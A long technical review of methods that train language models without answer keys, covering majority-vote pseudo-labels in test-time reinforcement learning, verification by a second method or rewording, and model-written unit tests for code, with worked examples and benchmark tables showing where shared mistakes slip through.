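*From the Inside Out*, by Yang and colleagues, proposes DistriTTRL, which combines a different confidence-based vote with a penalty for low diversity. The method collects confidence scores from the current and earlier steps, adjusts them for changes in the model, and uses them to split each question's samples into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. It treats the most common answer in the low-confidence group as probably wrong and removes it from the high-confidence group before the final vote. As the paper describes it, this rule would also remove a correct answer that is the most common in both groups, so the code presumably makes an exception.

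The penalty applies when the number of different answers to a question is at most a tenth of the number of samples, so at most three for 32 samples. It reduces the weight of such questions, often to almost nothing. This matters under GRPO because when 31 of 32 samples agree, each of them gets a weight of +0.18 and the remaining one gets −5.57. If the majority is wrong, that remaining sample may be the only correct one left. The penalty makes the correct answer disappear more slowly, but it can't turn that answer into the label. It also slows training on questions where the near-unanimous answer is right.

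For Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of DistriTTRL averaged 53.8% on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. TTRL averaged 51.6% and training on true answers gave 78.7%, so DistriTTRL closed about a twelfth of the gap between them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that answers of medium frequency are unreliable, so its method discards samples with such answers. This can keep a doubtful majority from earning rewards, but a wrong answer with a large majority still passes. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* can't correct such majorities either, because it addresses only sampling errors.

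### Changing the model before the votes

A developer can also improve the model before training it on majority votes. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. Training on majority votes then improved the model, but not when they had fine-tuned it on the same problems without the intermediate reasoning. They got the best results when they trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning it on the written-out solutions.

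Improving the model reduces the error that more samples cannot fix, because a better model's most common answer is wrong on fewer questions. But the improvement comes from solutions that someone had already checked against known answers, so it still requires an answer key.

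## Checking an answer by a second method

Most repairs to majority voting leave a wrong answer in place once it has a large majority. A model can also check its answer by a second method. For example, it can solve a question in words and then write a program for it, or answer a reworded version. Two different methods are less likely to lead to the same mistake than two samples of one method, so a match between them should be better evidence that the answer is right.

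Researchers checked language models' answers this way before they used the method for training. In *MathPrompter* (2023), Shima Imani and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the numbers in a word problem with variables and had a model write both an algebraic formula and a Python function. They accepted an answer only if the two gave the same results for several random values. Random values make a match by chance unlikely, but if the formula and the function are based on the same misreading of the problem, they agree for every value.

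### How different the two methods must be

Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell gave the classical analysis in 1998, when they introduced co-training. They wanted to sort university web pages with very few labeled examples. One classifier used the words on a page, another used the words in the links leading to it, and each labeled pages for the other to learn from. Blum and Mitchell proved that such a scheme can work if each set of words, or view, is enough to classify the page and the two views are independent given the true label. Independence means that once you know a page is a course page, the words on it don't help you predict the words in the links. One classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training data, and the other can learn in spite of them.

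With two methods, the equivalent condition is that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Suppose each method is right on 70% of questions, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both methods are right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.9%. If only matching answers are accepted, 98% of the accepted answers are right.

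Now suppose the model misreads 20% of the questions, and both methods then give the same wrong answer. On the rest, each method is independently right 87.5% of the time, which keeps its overall accuracy at 70%. The methods agree on the right answer for 61% of questions and on a wrong one for 20%. Only 75% of the accepted answers are right, because the check removes nearly all the other mistakes but none of the misreadings.

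Answers from two prompts to one model are far from independent, because the same weights, trained on the same text, produce both answers to the same question. Difficulty alone would break independence, since both methods tend to fail on hard questions.

A wrong set-up can pass a check by a second method. If a cyclist rides up a hill at 10 km/h and back down the same road at 30 km/h, the average speed for the whole ride is 15 km/h, because the climb takes three times as long as the descent. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and get 20. If a model makes this mistake in words and then turns its solution into code, the program computes (10 + 30) / 2 and also prints 20, so running it checks the arithmetic but not the formula. A program that starts from distance and time, and adds up the hours spent on each leg, prints 15 and exposes the error.

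### Running a program for every sample

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, adds a check of this kind to TTRL. The method, T3RL, keeps TTRL's 64 samples per question and passes each one to a verifier, a language model that writes a short Python program for an interpreter to run. If the output matches the sample's final answer, the sample counts as verified and gets extra weight in the vote, typically five votes instead of one. As in TTRL, every sample that gives the winning answer earns the reward, whether or not it was verified.

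Suppose 30 samples give a wrong answer and 10 give the right one. If six of the ten pass the check and none of the 30 does, the right answer wins by 34 votes to 30. If one of the 30 passes, the vote is tied, and if two pass, the wrong answer wins.

The verifier receives both the question and the sample. Its prompt tells it not to assume the reasoning is correct and to recompute the answer from the question if possible, but also lets it use the reasoning as a hint. In the cyclist example, it could therefore write either program. The check is best at catching arithmetic mistakes. If a sample sets up 2 × 10 × 30 / 40 correctly and then writes 12, the program prints 15 and the sample fails. But if the verifier copies a wrong formula from the sample, the program prints the same wrong answer and the sample passes.

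The table gives pass@1 in percent after plain TTRL and after T3RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

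T3RL did better in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 2.8 points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and 1.7 on MATH-500. Many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 favor T3RL. The headline gain of 31.6% is a relative figure for the five-point gain on AIME in the first row, which is one and a half problems out of 30.

The check changed the smallest share of labels on AIME, the hardest benchmark, where wrong majorities are most common. It changed the majority answer on 5.4% of AIME questions, compared with 10.8% for AMC and 12.9% for MATH-500, and not every change is a correction. If wrong majorities on AIME were anywhere near as common as the 63% that Zuo and colleagues started with, the check left most of them unchanged.

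A comparison without any training shows more clearly how much the check improves the labels. With 16 samples per question, a plain vote was right on 19.2% of AIME questions, 49.4% of AMC questions and 65.0% of MATH-500 questions. Adding the program check raised these figures to 20.8%, 51.5% and 65.5%. The gain from training on AIME was larger, perhaps because each improved vote also improves the model that produces the next vote.

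### Why a poor verifier still helps

The verifier was usually a small coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, which could solve only 1.7% of AIME questions itself. Across three models, it passed 41% to 59% of the correct samples, and only 25% to 39% of the samples it passed were correct. Its accuracy was 73% to 75%, but rejecting every sample would have scored higher, because most of the samples it passed were wrong.

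The check still helps because right samples pass more often than wrong ones. The reported rates imply that roughly a fifth of the wrong samples passed. If half of the right samples pass and a fifth of the wrong ones do, a right sample counts for 3 votes on average and a wrong one for 1.8. The right answer can then win even if a wrong answer has up to about 1.7 times as many samples. On a question like the cyclist's, however, the wrong formula may carry over into the code so consistently that wrong samples pass as often as right ones. The extra votes then don't change the result of a plain vote.

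At these rates, counting only verified samples would throw away about half of the right ones, and it was less reliable in the experiments. It is better to count all samples and give the verified ones extra weight. The exact weight mattered little, as two votes per verified sample worked nearly as well as five.

Running the code accounts for only part of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME, a verifier that ran no code raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and one that ran code raised it to 20.8%. When the model verified its own samples, accuracy reached only 16.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, though, checking their own samples worked almost as well as using the separate coding model. Those two models evidently wrote good enough code to catch some of their own mistakes, even though the same weights produced both the answers and the checks.

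A verifier can also be too weak. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, a model of the same size scored lower on all three benchmarks than it did after plain TTRL. In one case, the verifier wrote a program that was filled with comments and ended by printing 1, the answer it had copied from the sample. The sample passed because the program's output matched it.

Checking samples was still a better use of computing power than drawing more of them. T3RL with 16 samples per question scored 20.0% on AIME, while plain TTRL with 64 scored 15.8%, and T3RL used 60% fewer tokens.

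The largest gain came on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The verifier translated each solution into formal constraints, and Z3, a constraint solver, checked them. Plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%. Z3 does the deduction without error, so the main risk is a mistake in translating the puzzle. Because the puzzles consist of a few short, regular sentences, there are many fewer ways to set them up incorrectly than there are for competition mathematics problems.

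### Rewording the question

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, vary the question instead of the method. The model answers the original question, usually 16 times. It then generates the same number of new samples, and in each one it rewrites the question and solves its own version. The prompt's suggestions include turning the problem into a story, moving it to another field, adding irrelevant details or working backward from the result. In one case, an algebra problem about complex numbers became one about an elf trying to maximize the combined healing power of two spells.

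The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. If an answer has share p₀ on the original question and p₁ on the reworded one, then

score = 2 × p₀ × p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

An answer with 60% of the samples on the original and 10% on the reworded version scores 0.17. An answer with 35% and 45% scores 0.39 and becomes the label, even though it lost the vote on the original question. A plain vote over all the samples would make the same choice here, because 35 and 45 add up to more than 60 and 10. The two rules differ when the lopsided answer has the larger total. If one answer has 65% and 15% and another has 30% and 45%, the plain vote picks the first, while the harmonic mean picks the second by 0.36 to 0.24. The score can also be written as

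score = ½ × [(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ − p₁)² / (p₀ + p₁)],

which is the combined vote minus a penalty for depending on the wording.

The rule assumes that the right answer keeps about the same share of the samples however the question is worded, while the shares of wrong answers change. This is plausible for mistakes caused by an ambiguous phrase or a resemblance to a familiar problem. It is much less plausible for the cyclist question, because a story about a runner who climbs a staircase slowly and comes down quickly invites the same mistake. If the wrong answer gets 55% of the samples under both wordings and the right one gets 40%, their scores are 0.55 and 0.40, and the wrong answer wins.

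Wang and colleagues support the rule with a theorem. They start from a measure that rewards an answer for carrying information and penalizes it for depending on the wording, then show that the harmonic mean approximately maximizes this measure. The result depends on the size of the penalty, which they set to 2. With no penalty, the same derivation leads to the plain combined vote. They also exclude any answer whose two shares add up to 1 or more, reasoning that majority voting can handle those cases. But majority voting works there only if the majority is right, and the theorem doesn't cover a wrong answer that dominates both versions.

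They also observe that right answers match across the two wordings more often than wrong ones do. Right answers also tend to match more often when a model answers the same question twice with no change in wording, so the observation would support rewording only if the gap between right and wrong answers were larger with two wordings than with one.

### What rewording added

Wang and colleagues trained five models on each of six benchmarks, using the test questions without their answers. Among the methods that didn't use true answers, Self-Harmony came first or tied for first in 28 of the 30 cases. With the same total number of samples, it beat training on plain votes by an average of 3.6 points, but by only 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in the study.

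The scoring rule itself seems to add about one point. Keeping the reworded questions but labeling each version with its own majority answer lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B.

Self-Harmony would be most valuable on questions where the model is confidently wrong. The paper reports an advantage there too, but the figures are hard to interpret. By definition, more than half of the samples for each of these questions gave the same wrong answer, yet a plain majority vote, without any training, was right on 69% to 77% of the questions. The researchers may have chosen the questions with a different model or a different set of samples, but the figures as reported can't show that rewording corrects confident mistakes.

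Rewording also introduces errors. To test the rewritten questions, the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of grade-school problems in both versions. GPT-4o solved 98.4% of the originals and 87.3% of the rewritten ones, and Claude's results were almost the same. So about one rewrite in nine changed the answer or made the problem too confusing for a strong model. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice question about matrices in quantum mechanics into a scene from a play and left out the options. The harmonic mean penalizes an answer with 60% on the original and 10% on the rewrite, whether it is a mistake that depended on the wording or the right answer to a question that the rewrite garbled.

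At the other extreme, one "rewrite" repeated the original word for word, which amounts to drawing more samples. Even a good rewrite isn't a separate attempt, because the original question is still in the model's context when it solves the new one. During training, a rewrite earns a reward only if its solution reaches the pseudo-label, so training favors rewrites that lead to the answer the model already tends to give.

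The check in *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is even less independent. The method takes a majority vote on the original question, then includes the winning answer in the prompt used to generate reworded versions. If the vote was wrong, the reworded questions are meant to fit the wrong answer. The model then trains on these versions, with labels taken partly from a separate vote on each and partly from one vote across all of them. Qwen3-4B reached 36.7% accuracy on AIME with this method, compared with 26.7% with TTRL. The gain may have come from the additional questions rather than better labels.

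### Labels from a reworded question or a slower copy

In co-training, each of two classifiers labels examples for the other. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with two versions of a question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords every training question in advance, and the model being trained answers each version eight times. Its majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

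Swapping the labels made little difference to accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 81.2% on MATH-500 and 15.1% on AIME after training on the MATH problems. It scored 80.2% and 15.6% when it trained on both versions with each version's own majority answer as the label.

Swapping didn't reliably prevent collapse either. Training remained stable in runs of 170 to 220 steps on the 7,500 MATH problems, but it collapsed on about 14,100 harder problems from DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems may be easier to reword in varied ways. A model that gives the same answer to every problem also still earns the full reward when the labels are swapped. The harmonic mean has the same flaw, since an answer that appears in every sample for both versions gets the highest possible score. Self-Harmony didn't collapse in any of its 30 settings, but many of these used small sets such as AIME and AMC,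 where collapse is less likely anyway.

In the other version of Co-rewarding, the labels come from a slowly changing copy of the model. At first, the copy keeps about 99% of its own weights at each step and takes 1% from the model in training. The share it takes then shrinks towards zero. The copy answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label. If the model in training starts answering 0 to everything, it gets no reward for this until the copy does the same.

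This version remained stable on both sets of problems, where training on plain votes collapsed. The longest runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, or about three passes through the DAPO problems. That is too short to rule out a later collapse, since the most stable runs on plain votes collapsed only after about 1,000 steps. If the copy updates once per step, the original weights still make up about a fifth of it after 330 steps, and by then it has almost stopped changing. The last part of training is therefore close to training on fixed labels, which Shafayat and colleagues also found to be more stable.

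Letting the copy change was still worthwhile. With a frozen copy, label accuracy stayed almost flat, while with the moving copy it rose steadily. After training on the DAPO problems, Qwen3-8B's scores were:

| Source of the labels | AIME 2024 | AMC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 11.3% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapped labels from reworded questions | 11.9% | 51.2% | 88.0% |
| Slowly changing copy | 16.4% | 54.4% | 94.0% |
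| True answers | 24.6% | 61.8% | 87.2% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the slow copy beat true answers on GSM8K, but scores on that test depend heavily on how researchers run it. Zhang's group reports 27.8% for the untrained model, while Wang and colleagues report 84.8% for the same model. True answers still did much better on the two competition benchmarks.

The slow copy protects against mistakes the model picked up recently in training, but not against those it had from the start. If the original model usually averages the cyclist's two speeds, so does the copy, and 20 km/h becomes the label. Zhang and colleagues also tried a combination in which the copy's answer to the reworded question labels the original question, and its answer to the original labels the reworded one. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 17.7% on AIME and 53.8% on AMC, about the same as with the slow copy alone.

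## Checking code with tests the model wrote

A unit test checks a function by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with an expected output. For a function that squares numbers, a test might check that an input of 3 returns 9. People write the tests for most programming benchmarks, but new questions come without tests, so many systems have a model write both the program and its tests.

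### The expected output is a guess

A model writing a test can easily choose an input, but to supply the expected output it has to work out what a correct program would return, usually without having one to run. In one of the training experiments below, a function had to convert seconds into whole minutes. For an input of 3,781 seconds, the model gave the expected output as 3 minutes after the first round of training and 61 after the second, so a correct program would have failed both versions of the test. After the third round, it gave the right answer, 63.

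Running a program shows what it returns for a given input, whether it crashes and how long it takes. If two programs return different results for a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong. But passing a test means only that the result matches the expected output. If the model that wrote the program also guessed that output, the program and the test may share a misreading of the question.

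If a program is known to be correct, developers can run it to get a test's expected output instead of guessing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenX*, had a model write tests, kept the inputs, and ran a reference solution on them to get the outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 1.4 to 184. Most new questions have no reference solution, so developers have to judge programs and tests by how well they agree.

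### CodeT

The best-known method for doing this dates from 2022. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, used one model for both jobs:

1. The model writes 100 solutions to a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests.
2. A computer runs every solution on every test.
3. Solutions that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
4. Each group's score is its number of solutions multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
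5. The method returns any solution from the group with the highest score.

Using model-written tests to choose among solutions from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping solutions by their outputs and taking the largest group, without using the expected outputs the model had predicted, reached only 55.1%, so those predictions were useful. Better predictions helped more. InCoder, a weaker model, scored 34.4% on another benchmark with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from code-davinci-002.

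Counting solutions as well as tests can make up for mistakes in the tests. One HumanEval problem asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 solutions mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, while the 61 correct solutions passed 218. The correct group still scored higher, 13,298 to 6,780, because each group's score is its number of solutions multiplied by the number of tests they passed.

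CodeT assumes that the solutions and tests are independent random samples from the model. It also assumes that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so two of them rarely pass the same tests. Independent sampling is easy to arrange but, as with majority votes, it doesn't stop the solutions and tests from sharing a mistake.

### How a wrong program wins

Suppose a function should return the longest word in a list, or the first one if several are tied. The model writes ten solutions and ten tests. Six solutions return the last tied word, and four correctly return the first. Seven tests involve no ties, two expect the last tied word, and one expects the first.

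| Solutions that return | Number | Tests without ties passed | Tests with ties passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the last tied word (wrong) | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 × 9 = 54 |
| the first tied word (right) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 × 8 = 32 |

The wrong group wins easily. It would still win, by 6 × 7 = 42 to 4 × 10 = 40, if all three tests with ties had the right word as their expected output. Both groups pass the seven tests without ties, but those tests add more to the larger group's score.

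Failures like this were common with code-cushman-001, a weaker OpenAI model. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, it wrote at least one correct solution, but none was in the winning group. Chen and colleagues attributed 20% of these cases to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. In one ambiguous case, the function had to add the first and last numbers in a list. Four solutions added up the whole list instead, and they ranked above three correct ones.

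### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers tested whether separately written programs make independent mistakes long before language models could write code. Some safety-critical systems run several such versions of a program and take the majority output, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defense system, which had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

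Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Some of the programmers had made equivalent logical errors despite working separately.

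Agreement still has some value as a filter, since joint failures in the experiment affected only about one input in 800. But the experiment shows that writing programs separately is not enough to make their mistakes independent, even when different people write them. Samples from one language model have much more in common than 27 programmers do. Using different models only partly helps, because their errors are also correlated.

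### Training on programs that pass

CodeT selects an answer without changing the model. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between programs and tests to choose training data. Its method, Sol-Ver, trains a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write both the programs and the tests.

In Sol-Ver, the model first invents 103,280 problems from snippets of open-source code. For each problem, it writes several solutions and a set of test inputs. It finds each expected output by reasoning through the question several times and taking the majority answer. If at least one solution passes all the tests, Sol-Ver treats that solution and the tests as correct, and the model trains on both. A further training step, direct preference optimization, makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The rejected responses are solutions that failed the tests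 and expected outputs that lost the vote. The improved model then writes the data for the next round.

Lin's team also guarded against tests that are too easy to pass by choosing ones that exercise as many branches of the program as possible and expect varied outputs. If every test expects "true", a program that always returns "true" passes them all.

The table shows results on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, and LiveCodeBench, which collects newer problems from programming contests. To measure false positives, the researchers collected solutions that had failed the benchmarks' own tests and counted how many passed the model's tests.

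| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: correct programs | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP: correct expected outputs | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| MBPP: wrong programs that pass | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench: correct programs | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| LiveCodeBench: correct expected outputs | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
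| LiveCodeBench: wrong programs that pass | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

Most of the improvement in programming came in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct expected outputs doubled, but more than half were still wrong at the end, and nearly one in five wrong programs still passed. A low false-positive rate is evidence of good tests only if correct programs also pass, because a test with a nonsensical expected output rejects wrong programs too.

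Before this training, choosing solutions with the model's tests gave lower accuracy than using no tests. When the researchers sampled several solutions to each MBPP problem and ranked them by the model's best tests, accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for a single solution without tests. Part of the drop may come from the sampling, since the single solution used the most likely next token at each step.

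Requiring a solution to pass every test left only 45% of the problems with usable pairs in the first round. Accepting solutions that passed any of the tests raised the number of preference pairs from 12,525 to 25,525, but the trained model scored only 36.0% on MBPP, less than before training. Requiring solutions to pass 75% of the tests worked about as well as requiring them to pass all.

The strict rule can't catch a mistake that also wins the vote on expected outputs. In the longest-word example, suppose the majority answer for every list with ties is the last tied word. The six wrong solutions then pass every test, and the model learns to prefer them to the four correct ones.

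### Letting the programs vote on the output

A developer can find a test's expected output by running many candidate programs and taking their most common result, rather than having a model predict it. *rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, describes a training set built this way. GPT-4o wrote 1.57 million problems based on contest problems written by people. For each problem, it also wrote one program to generate inputs of different sizes and another to check that they obeyed the problem's rules. QwQ-32B then wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the developers ran them on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions gave identical outputs on all the inputs, the developers accepted both the outputs and those solutions. They lowered the threshold to 40% for difficult problems based on ones from the contest site Codeforces. About 381,000 problems, or 24%, passed this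 filter.

In a check of the labels, majority voting gave the right output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs from 64 problems with known solutions. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. Running code helps because a program can process a list of 100,000 numbers without the slips a model makes when it calculates in text.

The 96.8% figure may not hold for the invented problems. All 64 test problems were written by experts and had working solutions, while an invented problem can be ambiguous or impossible. The figure also counts outputs rather than problems, so the roughly 100 wrong outputs it implies could all belong to two or three problems or be spread across all 64. If a program has to pass every test, one wrong output makes every correct program for that problem fail.

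Agreement on 50 inputs rules out most accidental matches but, like the random values in *MathPrompter*, it can't detect a shared misreading. The six wrong longest-word programs would agree on every input and meet the 60% threshold exactly. If none of the inputs contained a tie, all ten programs would agree, and the developers would accept both the right and the wrong ones.

The data was still useful for training. A seven-billion-parameter model rose from 17.4% to 57.3% on LiveCodeBench. A similar model trained on only the invented problems reached 46.8%, so data selected by agreement produced a large gain without reference solutions. But the models trained on solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, so the result doesn't show how much a model could improve by training on its own data.

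### Rewarding the programmer and the tester together

In reinforcement learning, better tests can make the reward for programs more accurate, and better programs can help identify good tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition for when generated tests are good enough. Let p be the chance that a test's expected output is right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over the wrong program, per test, is then

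μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b.

If μ is positive, the correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than the wrong one, given enough tests. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to pass more of them.

In the longest-word example, eight of the ten tests are right, so p is 0.8. The wrong program passes seven of those eight and both wrong tests, so a is 0.875 and b is 1. This gives μ = 0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.1. Although 80% of the tests are right, more tests of the same kind would only increase the wrong program's lead.

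The training method in that paper, CURE, avoids the problem by using true tests. It doesn't need reference programs, but it does need true tests to reward the coder, which earns one point for each one its program passes. The true tests also show which programs are correct, so that the generated tests can be scored. A generated test that all correct programs pass earns one point for every wrong program it rejects, so very easy tests earn nothing. Any other generated test loses one point for every wrong program it accepts. CURE improved the programming accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by 5.3% on average. Tests from a model trained this way could then serve as the reward for training another model, with results competitive with those from true tests.

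*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the true tests. It runs sampled programs against sampled tests and uses a selection rule, such as CodeT's, to pick the programs that are probably correct. Those programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A test gets 1 if a randomly chosen program from the selected group passes it, and more if it rejects mutants, which are copies of that program with small deliberate changes. The extra reward is there so that the tester can't do well by writing tests that every program passes.

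If the selected group is wrong, this extra reward can favor the wrong tests. A program that returns the last tied word typically replaces its current best word when the next one is at least as long. A common mutation changes "at least as long" to "longer", which makes the program correct. A test that expects the last tied word earns extra reward for rejecting this correct mutant. Under the paper's formula, even a test that rejects every program would earn the full mutation bonus, though the code may prevent this.

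Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without any true tests improved its programming by 14.5% and its test writing by 15.6% relative to the starting model. Fan's team found that a fixed selection rule gets less accurate as the programmer and tester change, which they call selector drift. Recalibrating the rule during training with as few as ten labeled problems raised the gains to 21.6% and 24.3%, close to what training with true tests achieved. About a third of the larger programming gain therefore came from recalibrating with those few labeled problems.

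Other papers try to stop wrong programs from passing because the tests contain the same mistakes. *Code-A1* (2026) trains two models against each other, one to write programs and the other to write tests. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses programs and tests to check each other over several rounds, without training the model, and includes a step for breaking up false matches between them. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) bases new tests on nearly correct programs, since those contain the mistakes that ordinary tests miss.

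### How many generated tests are wrong

Newer models still write many wrong tests. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 coding model, write tests for two sets of difficult Python problems. When a model wrote each complete test in one step, 35% to 70% of the tests were valid, meaning that a known correct program passed them. Fixing the input first and taking a majority vote on the rest of the test raised this to between 51% and 77%.

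The researchers then filtered the tests with a variant of CodeT. They scored each group of programs by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs, so that large groups counted for less. They took a program from the highest-scoring group and deleted every test it failed. This greatly improved the tests, although 9% to 16% of those remaining were still invalid. The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests it started with.

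The square root would help if all three tests with ties in the longest-word example were right. The correct group would then win by 20 to 17.1, whereas CodeT would choose the wrong group. With the original tests, the wrong group still wins, by 22 to 16.

Graduate students examined 100 invalid tests to find out what had gone wrong. In 28, the model expected behavior the question had not asked for. In 19 it used a programming library incorrectly, in 15 it misunderstood the function's purpose, and in 12 it misread an edge case. Another 12 came from an unclear description, and the remaining 14 broke the stated input rules or expected the wrong output format. Taherkhani and colleagues argue that carefully checked programs will expose invented requirements. That is plausible when a requirement appears in only one test. Unclear descriptions are a greater risk because the same model writes both the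 tests and the programs, and may resolve the ambiguity the same way in both.

Valid tests can also be too weak. Even with some invalid tests still included, the filtered sets caught only 55% to 85% of mutants. Some of the mutants they missed may behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them.

### Removing bad tests can let bad programs back in

Deleting a test can only let more programs pass, including wrong ones. In the longest-word example, the filter in *Consistency Meets Verification* would choose a program that returns the last tied word and delete the one test it fails, which is the only test that caught the mistake. The *Olmo 3* rule of deleting failed tests once a solution passes more than 80% would also delete that test, because the wrong program passes 90%.

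In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on contest problems that had both right and wrong human solutions. A model wrote programs that generated new inputs, and human solutions supplied the expected outputs, which made the outputs much more reliable than a model's guesses. On 257 problems, the average share of wrong solutions passing fell from 8.27% to 2.11% with the new tests, but the share of supposedly right solutions passing also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

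Some of those rejections were correct. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had passed before and rejected only three labeled as right. Manual inspection suggested that those three labels were mistaken. Other tests were too slow or broke the problem's rules. The team therefore deleted tests that made too many solutions labeled as right time out, crash or return the wrong output, but limited how many they could delete per problem. In a sample of 50 problems, this let many right solutions pass again, but on some problems it also let wrong ones through. If more than 5% of the wrong solutions still passed, the team dropped the problem.

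Without labeled solutions, a developer can't tell whether a test that most programs fail contains a wrong guess about the expected output or is the only test to catch a common mistake.

Tests that people wrote also let wrong programs through. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 fixes to real software that had passed their tests during reinforcement learning. It classed 87 as wrong and 97 as right, and could not classify the other 116. For tasks with overly strict tests, the researchers disabled the faulty checks, and 706 of the 3,613 fixes that had earned no reward then passed.

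False positives may affect what a model learns less than their number suggests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on MBPP for 400 steps, once with the original tests and once with a much larger set. The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the study found no corresponding difference on held-out problems. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

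## Agreement between different models

When one model writes both a program and its tests, it can repeat the same misreading in both. Developers can instead compare answers from models that different companies trained. *Teach Me After You Learn It* describes dropping questions on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 disagreed. Models from different companies may make different mistakes because their weights differ, but their overlapping training data may also lead them to share some. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers made some of the same errors even though they worked separately.

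### Four models, one answer each

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tests a panel of four models: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves the question once without seeing the others' work, and the most common final answer becomes the panel's answer.

Liu compared the panel with other ways of choosing an answer by applying each method to the same 12 candidate solutions per question, all written by Qwen3-235B. Self-consistency chose the most frequent answer. Self-scoring had Qwen3-235B rate each candidate from 0 to 10 and chose the one rated highest. The panel method had the other three models solve the question and chose the candidate whose answer most of them had reached. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was right, which is the upper limit on accuracy for any method that chooses among them.

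| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Panel | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
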